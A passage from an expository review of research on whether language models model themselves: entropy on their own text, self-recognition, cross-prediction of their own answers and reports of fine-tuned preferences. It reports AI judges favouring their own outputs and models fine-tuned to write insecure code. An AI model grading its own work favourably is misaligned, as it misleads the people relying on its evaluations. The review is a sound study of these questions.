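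A separate experiment tested whether the state recorded that the network had recently acted. Ye divided time into acting, the 50 steps after acting, and longer quiet periods. Even with training aimed at these categories, a linear probe identified only 12.3% of the steps in the 50-step window. Making the action 1.5 times as strong added just 1.9 percentage points. Ye then gave the network feedback about its actions, in the form of a running trace:

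$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t|$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action at step *t*. With the trace as an extra input, the probe identified 56.5% of the steps. Ye calls the earlier failure an "encoding gap" between using an action for prediction and representing it in a readable form.

The improvement is unsurprising, because the trace is a record of recent actions. A trace of 1 at the end of a burst decays to 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty. In both versions of the experiment, the actions were random and came from outside the network. The experiment therefore tested memory for a disturbance Ye had labelled as the network's action, not knowledge of a choice the network had made. The percentages are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a probe that always output "recently acted" would identify every step that followed a recent action.

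The low figure without the trace is roughly what we would expect from the theory of causal states. The action affected the signal immediately. After it stopped, remembering it would help to predict later input only if the timing of the bursts followed a pattern. Otherwise, an ideal predictor could forget it. Ye also measured how much a predictor's error fell when it received the current action as an input. The reduction was 80.7% with the trace and 81.1% without it, so the trace did not make knowing the current action more useful. When the actions were random, the reduction was 98.8%, so knowing about an action can evidently improve predictions whether or not the system chose it.

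A system that acts can also reduce its prediction errors without learning more about itself. When Ye used the prediction loss to train the network's choice of movements on a two-dimensional grid, the movements became almost constant, which made the network's input easier to predict.

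## How language models react to their own text

G. and Lindsey tested whether language models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities while it read various texts, so the model never had to answer a question about authorship.

### Entropy on own text and on other models' text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These texts differ in many ways besides authorship, so G. and Lindsey ran a better-controlled comparison. Five post-trained models from different developers, including Llama, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?", and each model then read everyone's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, whereas all five would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's if those were simply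 easier to predict.

In those readings, the answers were in the assistant's turn of a chat. With Llama as the reader, the effect was smaller but still present when the answers were in the user's turn or had no chat markers.

The base version of Llama showed no such effect. However, it was reading the post-trained version's answers, not its own. G. and Lindsey covered this case with OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights that is available at several stages of training. After the base stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example dialogues. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify. At each stage, the model read its own text and the other models' answers:

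| Stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Difference grows | Difference grows most |

SFT and DPO both use text that exists before training starts, so a model can acquire this reaction without practising on its own output. The base model's result is a little less certain than it appears in the table, because base models tend to write less orderly text than assistants do, which could hide a small advantage for their own writing.

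The effect also depends on model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The abstract's claim that on-policy entropy is three to four times lower "across model families and size classes" does not fit the absence of the effect in the smallest models.

To test whether models react only to the default assistant's voice, G. and Lindsey instructed all five models to write and read as pirates, and then as scientists. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When they varied Llama's writing and reading characters separately, its entropy was lowest if the two matched, especially if both were the default assistant.

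All these models were much less capable than the best available when the paper appeared, and the questions were simple. G. and Lindsey did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of other software. Telling these sources apart would matter more in such tasks.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey suggest that a model registers how surprising each token was and becomes more certain when the tokens are unsurprising. Sharpening a model's probabilities before sampling makes the sampled tokens less surprising on average. For example, squaring and rescaling the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the average surprise from 0.61 to 0.49 nats. In an experiment with the base version of Llama, the model's entropy fell as these less surprising tokens accumulated, but stayed roughly level without sharpening.

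To measure the effect more directly, the researchers held the preceding text fixed and added a single token, chosen from anywhere between the model's likeliest and less likely options. They then measured the entropy of the following prediction. If *H* is the entropy before the token arrives, *S* is the token's surprise and Δ*H* is the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

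$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, or how far the token's surprise exceeded the model's expected surprise. The sensitivity *a* sets how strongly the model reacts to it. For example, if *a* = 0.2, β = 0 and the entropy is 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 3 nats raises the next entropy by 40%, to 1.4 nats, while a surprise of 0.5 nats lowers it by 10%, to 0.9 nats.

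The fitted sensitivity was similar for the post-trained model at the start of a chat answer and for both the post-trained and base models on web text. The intercept β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat. If β were −0.3, a token exactly as surprising as expected would reduce the entropy from 1 nat to 0.7 nats.

The chat measurements all came from the first token of an answer, before the model had written anything it could recognise. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), surprise was very high on the first token of a reply and dropped sharply within a few tokens, whether or not the instructions matched the character who had written the reply. The negative intercept may therefore partly reflect how answers begin.

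The equation also suggests how a model could react to its own text without representing who wrote it. When a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, the average excess surprise is zero, so this mechanism leaves its entropy roughly unchanged. Another writer's text is often more surprising than the model expects, which would raise the model's entropy. Post-training could increase the difference by making the model more confident about how an answer should continue. G. and Lindsey consider the related possibility that greater confidence produces less surprising text, which further increases the model's confidence.

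To look for the mechanism inside Llama, they grouped activations by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise. Steering towards the high end raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards the low end reduced it, by roughly as much as the groups differed in surprise. They found a similar curve for the model's entropy, but steering along its full range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only about 0.04 nats in chat. The activations therefore contained both quantities, but only surprise had a substantial effect on the output. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so they are not exactly comparable.

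Llama's representation of surprise is a good candidate for a model of its own processing. Like the weather program that tracked its own errors, Llama represents how badly a prediction failed and becomes less certain after a failure. The base model had a similar sensitivity, so next-token training alone may be enough to produce this.

The representation may not concern the model's own prediction. Updating a belief about a hidden Markov source yields the surprise of each token as a by-product, but a transformer has to compute it separately. At layer 21 of Llama's 80 layers, where the researchers displayed the curves, attention can only retrieve what earlier layers computed at previous positions, so it can't use the finished prediction from layer 80. The network must be using either a partial prediction or some other clue, such as how rare the token is in general, that reflects the text rather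 than the model itself.

### A topic chosen before the first word

A post-trained model also seems to choose its topic before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. In 50 sampled answers to each open prompt, the post-trained Llama chose the same topic much more often than the base model did, and this held for all eight prompts.

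This shows that the prompt largely determines the topic, but not that the model represents its choice in advance. The researchers therefore interfered with any plan by prefilling the answer with the first few words of Llama's own answer to the specific prompt, for example "Haggis is". So the wording was the model's own, but the topic usually differed from the one it would have chosen for the open prompt.

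The post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer when the prefill followed the open prompt than when it followed the specific one. This held for all eight topics in the paper's chart, although one sentence in the text gives the opposite result. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a question that the base model would otherwise have treated as wide open.

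In another experiment, Llama had to answer a question and then judge whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The instructions gave a 50% chance of this. After Llama finished answering, G. and Lindsey replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair. They left the answer and its cache entries unchanged.

If Llama had freely written about another food, giving it the cache from the haggis prompt could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight pairs, though not at every point where the researchers tried switching the cache. Switching the cache could also make Llama fail to report a real prefill. In five pairs where Llama reliably noticed a prefill, it initially gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. With the cache that matched the inserted topic, the probability fell below 0.01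 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the cache at the user's tokens holds an intention, and that the model compares its answer with this intention when it has to judge that answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets its prefill experiments similarly and suggests that such a check might explain how models recognise their own text.

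The patch's effect also has a simpler explanation. The prompt that supplied the new cache contained the word "haggis", so the patch also changed what the model could retrieve about the user's request. An answer about pizza does not fit a request for haggis, whatever the model had planned. A stronger test would exchange caches between two prompts that name no topic but lead the model to choose different ones. The unpatched results provide some support for a stored intention, because Llama detected the haggis prefill even though haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". But Llama could also have detected the prefill from its abrupt opening.

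The reasons that models give for their verdicts may also be unreliable. In one published transcript, Llama's stated reason for judging an answer prefilled is that its first sentence sounds "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". It had been instructed to look for changes of style. But the patches reversed verdicts without changing the text of the answers, so style cannot have decided those cases.

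The verdict does not depend on the surprise representation. G. and Lindsey split the patch's effect on attention into a part within the directions for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. A model may therefore use one mechanism to react to an off-plan opening with higher entropy and another to report it.

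If the intention is real, it connects memory with prediction more closely than shared storage does. While processing the question, the model predicts something about its own answer, and the cache stores that prediction. The intention is this remembered prediction, which the model later retrieves to judge what it wrote. Surprise also compares an observation with a prediction, so both comparisons require the model to keep a prediction until there is something to compare it with. But the model computes surprise after every token and checks the intention only when someone asks, and the two comparisons rely on different internal directions. This is evidence that observing, remembering and predicting depend on each other, but not that they are a single mechanism.

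### Is recognising one's own text only a matter of low perplexity?

Other researchers ask models directly to identify their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that several models could distinguish their summaries from those of people and other models. This ability correlated with a preference for their own text when the models acted as judges.

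Both results might arise because models favour predictable text, since a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this with conversations in which people had picked the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Most of the smaller models favoured low-perplexity answers, often more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether they had written one of the answers.

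This is good evidence about preference in those smaller models. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it. A judge may also favor predictable text without identifying it as its own.

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a model can recognize its own text. The post-trained model could tell its own text from human text, but the base model could not. The post-trained model also seemed able to tell its text from that of other AI models, but most of this apparent ability disappeared when the researchers cut all texts to the same length.

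Perplexity explained little of the remaining ability. Its correlation with the model's choices was at most 0.16 and often had the wrong sign. In most comparisons, the model would have done better by choosing the text with lower perplexity.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compares summaries by four small models with human summaries of the same news articles. When a model could see the article and instructions, its own summary had lower perplexity than a human one in 97% to 99.7% of possible pairs. Without the article and instructions, the figure fell to between 32% and 52%. A classifier trained on the model's activations still ranked almost 99% or more of pairs correctly. The activations evidently contain more information than the perplexity score, though the classifier only had to distinguish a model from human writers, not from other models.

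Low perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a model wrote a text, because memorised text has low perplexity. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on famous passages yet correctly classified them as not its own. It gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 on its own summaries and close to zero on the famous passages.

A better test compares two possible writers. Let *S*<sub>self</sub>(*x*) and *S*<sub>other</sub>(*x*) be the total surprise of text *x* under the model's own probabilities and under another writer's. By Bayes' rule,

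$$\ln\frac{P(\text{self}\mid x)}{P(\text{other}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{self})}{P(\text{other})} + S_{\text{other}}(x) - S_{\text{self}}(x)$$

If the surprise of a summary is 30 nats under the model's probabilities and 36 under the other writer's, the odds that the model wrote it rise by a factor of *e*⁶, or about 400. If the surprise of a proverb is 4 nats under both, that low value is no evidence of who wrote it.

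G. looked for signs of such a comparison by having Llama write summaries as 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon. Llama then judged the summaries, both in character and as the default assistant. As the assistant, it was less willing to claim a summary as its own when its entropy on the text was high compared with that of the character that wrote it (r = −0.81).

The characters that differed most from the assistant followed a different pattern. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. For these characters, how far their entropy fell below the assistant's on the same text better predicted whether they claimed it. G. tried every character as the standard of comparison, and the assistant ranked in the top three of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. G. suggests that the model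 in effect compares how likely its current character and the assistant are to have written the text. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not test this mechanism directly.

G. found that steering along an entropy direction changes claims of authorship. Llama normally gave "Me" a probability of 0.16 on human summaries, but strong steering raised this to 0.99. Authorship claims can therefore depend on entropy-related activations in a way that the prefill verdict does not. But the steered model claimed nearly every text as its own, so steering made it more likely to say "Me" without improving its ability to recognise its own text. Steering only the tokens of the summary never made Llama claim human text.

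### Quality, question format and genuine recognition

A model may also claim to have written a text because the text looks good. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own answers almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When models had to choose between two texts, the results were closely related whether they were asked which one they had written or which one was better.

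Models could still recognize their own text to some extent after accounting for differences in quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would tell its own text from that of a competitor with an equal rating on a public leaderboard. When both texts were in the user's message, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 test configurations, and clearly above it for 17. Results were weaker when the model judged a single text, especially one in the assistant's turn.

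The format of the question helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below the 90% baseline accuracy. Many almost never answered "yes", even when the text was their own. A model that always answers "no" may still find its own text more familiar than other text, and asking it to choose between two texts could reveal this.

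St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text. The models generally improved even in formats and subjects they had not practised, and the training could make them favour their own answers more when acting as judges. Recognition can therefore contribute to favouritism, though models can also favour their own text without recognising it.

### Signals that the answers misread

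A model can be wrong about whether it wrote a text even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked three models whether they had written individual texts. Their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, although their activations had a different structure for their own text than for other text. The researchers built a classifier from these differences and used its decision to edit the final activations, which raised the accuracies to 83%, 66% and 88%.

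The improvement shows that the activations contained useful information, but the classifier was trained on texts labelled by author, and the editing pushed the model to give the classifier's answer. The original model may have had no way to discover which differences indicated its own authorship.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines the related judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, so its results concern AI authorship in general, not a model's own authorship. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on short chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Linear probes distinguished human from AI text well in all three. On the chat messages, which were the hardest, the median probe ranked about 83% of human–AI pairs correctly. A classifier using only word frequencies ranked about 89% correctly, so telling the texts apart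 did not require anything specific to the network.

The models' answers were often near chance, and some were consistently wrong. After post-training, one Qwen model ranked only about 24% of the newspaper pairs correctly, so reversing its rankings would have made it a fairly good judge. A general reluctance to answer "AI" cannot explain this, because it would affect human and AI texts alike. For the chat messages, most post-trained models treated features such as long words and many nouns as signs of AI authorship, which was wrong for that collection.

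Post-training made the answers worse on average and in 14 of 18 comparisons. Laubrock tested whether training examples can change how a model interprets what it represents by fine-tuning a base model on ordinary dialogues, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The labelled examples improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, possibly because features that indicate AI writing in news can indicate human writing in chats.

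Pilot tests with newer commercial models came closer to self-recognition. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI chat messages, but they identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. The messages imitated students, and student feedback had helped make some of them more convincing. Claude's confidence ratings still ranked AI messages above human ones more often than chance, so the ratings contained some information about who wrote the messages even when its verdict was wrong.

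### The assistant's turn as a mark of ownership

In an ordinary conversation, a model has a much easier clue than style, because the chat software marks whose turn it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied this clue by placing identical messages in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message, which contains the developer's instructions. Of 25 models, 13 had internal representations that distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also report which messages were theirs, and none of the other 12 could. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability of all seven being among the 13 would be 0.004.

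Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. In every layer, they replaced an assistant message's values along eight directions with the values the same text had as a user message. The models almost stopped identifying the message as their own. The opposite edit made them more likely to identify a user's message as their own, though the size of this effect varied widely between models. The models still answered arithmetic questions correctly, so the edits had not simply disrupted them.

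The mark also affected behaviour when no one asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should let the user guess if the message was in the assistant's turn, and guess if it was in the user's turn. In models that could play reliably, changing the mark could change their role.

This represents the model's role in the conversation, and it affects what the model does next. It does not identify who wrote the words, because the experimenters could put any text in the assistant's turn, and a prefilled answer is marked the same way as one the model generated. To reject a prefilled answer, a model needs other evidence, such as a mismatch with its usual style or with what it was about to generate.

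## Whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than others can

Recognising a text means judging words that already exist, whereas a self-model has to predict answers the system has not yet given, beyond the trivial case of the next token. Accurate predictions would not prove that the system has privileged access to itself, since an outsider who had studied enough of its answers might do just as well. Researchers have therefore compared how well models predict themselves and one another.

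### The cross-prediction test

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model, M1, predicts its own behaviour better than a second model, M2, does. Both models train on records of M1's answers, then predict M1's answers to new prompts. If M1 predicts more accurately, it presumably has information about itself that the records lack. The experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

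The forecasts concern a property of the answer. For example, the prompt might be to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and the question might be what the second character of the response would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right forecast is "u". Asking for the whole response would be too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the sentence. Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking option in a business decision. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

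Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each predictor on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. Before this training, the models forecast themselves about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy about itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%. Their accuracy about each other was much lower:

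| Predictor | Forecasting Llama 70B | Forecasting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The advantage appears in both columns, so something about the match between predictor and target must contribute to accuracy. If accuracy were just the predictor's skill plus the target's predictability, the two self-predictions would add up to the same total as the two cross-predictions, whichever model was more capable. The totals are 97.9 points for self-prediction and 68.4 for cross-prediction. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

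The models also learned something about how likely their different answers were, although the training examples recorded only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character gives "a" a probability of 0.7. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Another model trained on the same examples to predict Llama still had an average error of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other properties.

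In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other prompts, but it received no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The figures were 76% and 24% for questions about ethical choices, but 24.9% and 18.3% for the third character of the response. A model relying on a fixed list of its old habits would have kept making the old forecasts, so this result counts against a stored self-description as the main explanation.

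The advantage had limits. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier and fuller account, reports that when the response was long, models predicted it no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. They failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. They could learn to predict whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but they had no advantage over other models on this task. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Training models to predict themselves also did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks in which copies of a model had to coordinate. Newer models may do better on all of these.

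### Similarity as an alternative to introspection

A model that predicts others by assuming they are like it will predict itself best, even without special access to itself, because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate the effect of similarity from that of special access by including nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo trained from different random starting weights.

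They compared what a model does with what it reports. For two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, the direct measure is the difference in log probability that the model gives them:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$$

To obtain the reported measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers, and took the difference between the answers' log probabilities. They averaged this difference over both orders of presentation to remove any preference for one position. They then calculated how well model A's reports followed its own direct measures and how well those reports followed model B's.

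If the correlation were always 0.2 times the similarity between the two models, A's reports would have a correlation of 0.20 with A itself (similarity 1), 0.18 with a near twin (similarity 0.9) and 0.10 with a model from another family (similarity 0.5). A's reports would match A best, but only because A is most similar to itself. Privileged access would raise the correlation above what similarity predicts, and only for A.

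Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights and found that a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near twin. Their analysis used 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. After the researchers accounted for similarity, the correlation was 0.05 lower for a model with itself than for unrelated pairs of models. The same pattern appeared when models chose which of two words better continued a text, whether the text came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or random strings of words.

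The models answered the grammar questions well, so a failure to understand them does not explain the result. But the correlations between reports and probabilities for grammar never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, which leaves little room for an advantage to show. The models also received no training in self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* did poorly without it too. The study therefore does more to demonstrate a better control than to refute the earlier result. Settling the question still requires fine-tuning a near twin of M1 on M1's answers, rather than a model from another family (such as GPT-4o for Llama), and checking whether M1 still predicts itself better.

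### Computing the answer and reading off the property

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself. If M1 were asked for the second character of its response about the mountain, its earlier layers would compute "Fuji", just as they would if it were completing the sentence, and its later layers would extract the "u". Evan Hubinger proposed much the same mechanism for the Predict-O-Matic.

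If a model predicts its own answer by first computing it internally, that would explain several features of its forecasts. A network can compute one word in a single pass through its layers, but not a whole film review, so forecasts about long answers should fail. If the early layers produce a full set of probabilities for the next word, the forecasts can reflect how likely each answer is, even though training recorded only the likeliest. And when fine-tuning changes the answers, the forecasts change too, because they depend on the same computation.

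Self-simulation also explains why similarity matters. Another model could predict M1's behaviour by computing its own answer and assuming that M1 would give the same one. The prediction would be right whenever the two models' answers match, so a model very similar to M1 might predict M1 almost as well as M1 does. On this explanation, M1 has an advantage because it simulates itself using its own weights.

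Like the Predict-O-Matic, a network that worked this way would model its own behaviour without needing to identify the simulated system as itself. It would also learn nothing about how it arrives at its answers. The proposed mechanism remains untested, but patching could test it. If an experimenter replaced the activations for "Fuji" with those for "Etna" in the middle layers, the forecast should change from "u" to "t".

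Self-simulation also raises the question of what should count as an outsider with the same evidence. Anyone who can run M1 could give it the original prompt and read the second character of its response, which takes less computation than training another model and is more accurate than asking M1 to predict the character. *Looking Inward* concedes that its tasks have no practical use for this reason. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require introspection to provide information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a self-simulation that takes as much computation as running the model, though the paper still cites the cross-prediction results as evidence of privileged access.

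They were criticising a looser definition of introspection from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025). It requires only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause the report. In the paper's example, a Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random, was high or low.

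Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, asking them to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and no better than chance.

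These results are good evidence that the reports followed style. They are weaker evidence about introspection in general, because sampling happens outside the network and temperature is not one of its internal states. A model could still infer the temperature by comparing the total surprise of its tokens (their summed negative log probability) with the total its own predictions imply, but a short sentence provides little evidence. Squaring and rescaling probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as in the earlier example, is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. Over ten tokens, this reduces the total surprise by about 1.2 nats, no more than the total typically varies by chance. Over a hundred tokens, the reduction would be about three times the chance variation.

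### Describing tendencies learned in fine-tuning

By simulating itself, a model can predict what it would answer, but not explain why. Betley and colleagues (2025) took a step towards explaining why by fine-tuning models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, without ever naming the tendency. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse with no examples in front of them. Models that had learned to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the experiment.

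Song, Mahowald and Hu offer a deflationary explanation. Text on the internet already links unsafe code with talk of doing dangerous things, so training a model on such code could also make it more likely to produce matching descriptions. Training on risky choices could likewise make it more likely to produce the word "risk-seeking".

Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation harder to apply by using random preferences. They invented 100 characters' decisions, such as Macbeth choosing a flat or Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each decision involved five attributes, and each attribute had a weight ω drawn at random between −100 and 100. The character always picks the option with the higher total:

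$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here *o<sub>i</sub>* is the option's rating on attribute *i*. Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which common sense would not help anyone guess. If Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, a flat that rates 1 on both scores −20 and loses to one that rates 0 on both, if their other attributes are equal.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They then estimated the weights each model was using from a fresh set of its choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had mostly learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated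 weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01.

Training the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. For these characters, the models relied on their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. For comparison, the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

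The models were not inferring the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices might also have trained the models to report the weights, without any introspection. Training could have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes low light and high ceilings", and both the choices and the reports could draw on it. That would be at most a stored self-description, and arguably a description of Macbeth rather than of the model.

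The results also do not establish privileged access. The researchers checked the weights by estimating them from the 5,000 choices, so a different model that studied the same choices might report the weights just as accurately. The study did not include such a model. Another model with similar assumptions about Jean Valjean might also do well on the new characters.

Steering could help to distinguish a report that depends on the current decision process from one that repeats a stored description. An experimenter would shift the model's preferences during a run, without further training, and then ask the model to report its preference weights. If it made the new choices but reported the old weights, the reports would have come from a stored description. *Looking Inward* used similar logic in its changed-behaviour test, but changed the behaviour through more fine-tuning.

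### A broader benchmark

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, treat self-prediction as computing some function of a model's policy π, the rule that gives the probability of each next token in any context. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, which models answer without fine-tuning and mostly without written reasoning:

- forecasting a particular word of the response, from the first to the tenth
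- forecasting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would take after reasoning at length
- identifying which of five similar questions led to a given response
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word

Naphade and colleagues report that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, on average across the tasks (p = 0.021). This extends the cross-prediction result to models without special training, but the comparison does not account for similarity between models, a weakness that Song, Mahowald and Hu identified.

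The advantage may also be confined to some tasks. The results include an unexplained row labelled "Self Introspection". If it gives the models' average score on themselves, and the other rows give each model's average score on its peers, self-prediction did better on the ethical dilemmas (68.7% against 62.5%) and slightly better on word forecasts (54.6% against 52.3%), but worse on identifying the question (39.1% against 43.4%). Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, so that task is of little use for comparing them.

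The dilemma task included a further test. The researchers first recorded how often a model chose each side after reasoning. They then asked for an immediate answer in two ways, either by posing the dilemma or by asking what the model would eventually choose. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

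If a model chooses side A 90% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that gives A a probability of 0.6 diverges from that rate by 0.23 nats, while a forecast of 0.8 diverges by 0.04. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons.

Asking a model what it would decide after reflection might simply prompt a more careful answer, without any forecast. The researchers' study of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. With the forecasting question, attention in layer 60 spread over more of the text, and copying that attention pattern into the ordinary run produced 23.9% of the shift in the model's preference. The researchers conjecture that this wider attention leads the model to analyse the dilemma more broadly. A useful control would be to ask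 the model what a different careful reasoner would choose. If the answers shifted by the same amount, the effect would not depend on self-knowledge.

The researchers also propose how such abilities arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer each of 500 questions with a random label as its first or second word, then asked what its first or second word would be. The model tended to give the label it had learned, although it had not been trained on that kind of question. But the forecasting question refers to a prompt that the model had learned to associate with the label, and the researchers restricted its output to the 50 possible labels, so the model could have given the learned response without forecasting anything. This explanation works less well for *Looking Inward*, where the model had to extract a property from its answer rather than just repeat it.

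### What privileged access leaves out

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that passing a cross-prediction test, even against a near twin, would not amount to introspection in a strong sense. Besides privileged access, they require second-order computation, in which a report comes from a representation about another representation. They compare this to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. On this view, a model that simulates its own answer has privileged access but lacks second-order computation, because it only does more of its usual processing.

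Their condition is stricter than having a model of one's own processing in the sense used so far. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be reliable but which they would not count as monitoring. No measure of accuracy can distinguish such a rule from monitoring, because both can produce the same reports. Telling them apart requires a situation in which the two would behave differently, and eventually evidence from inside the network.

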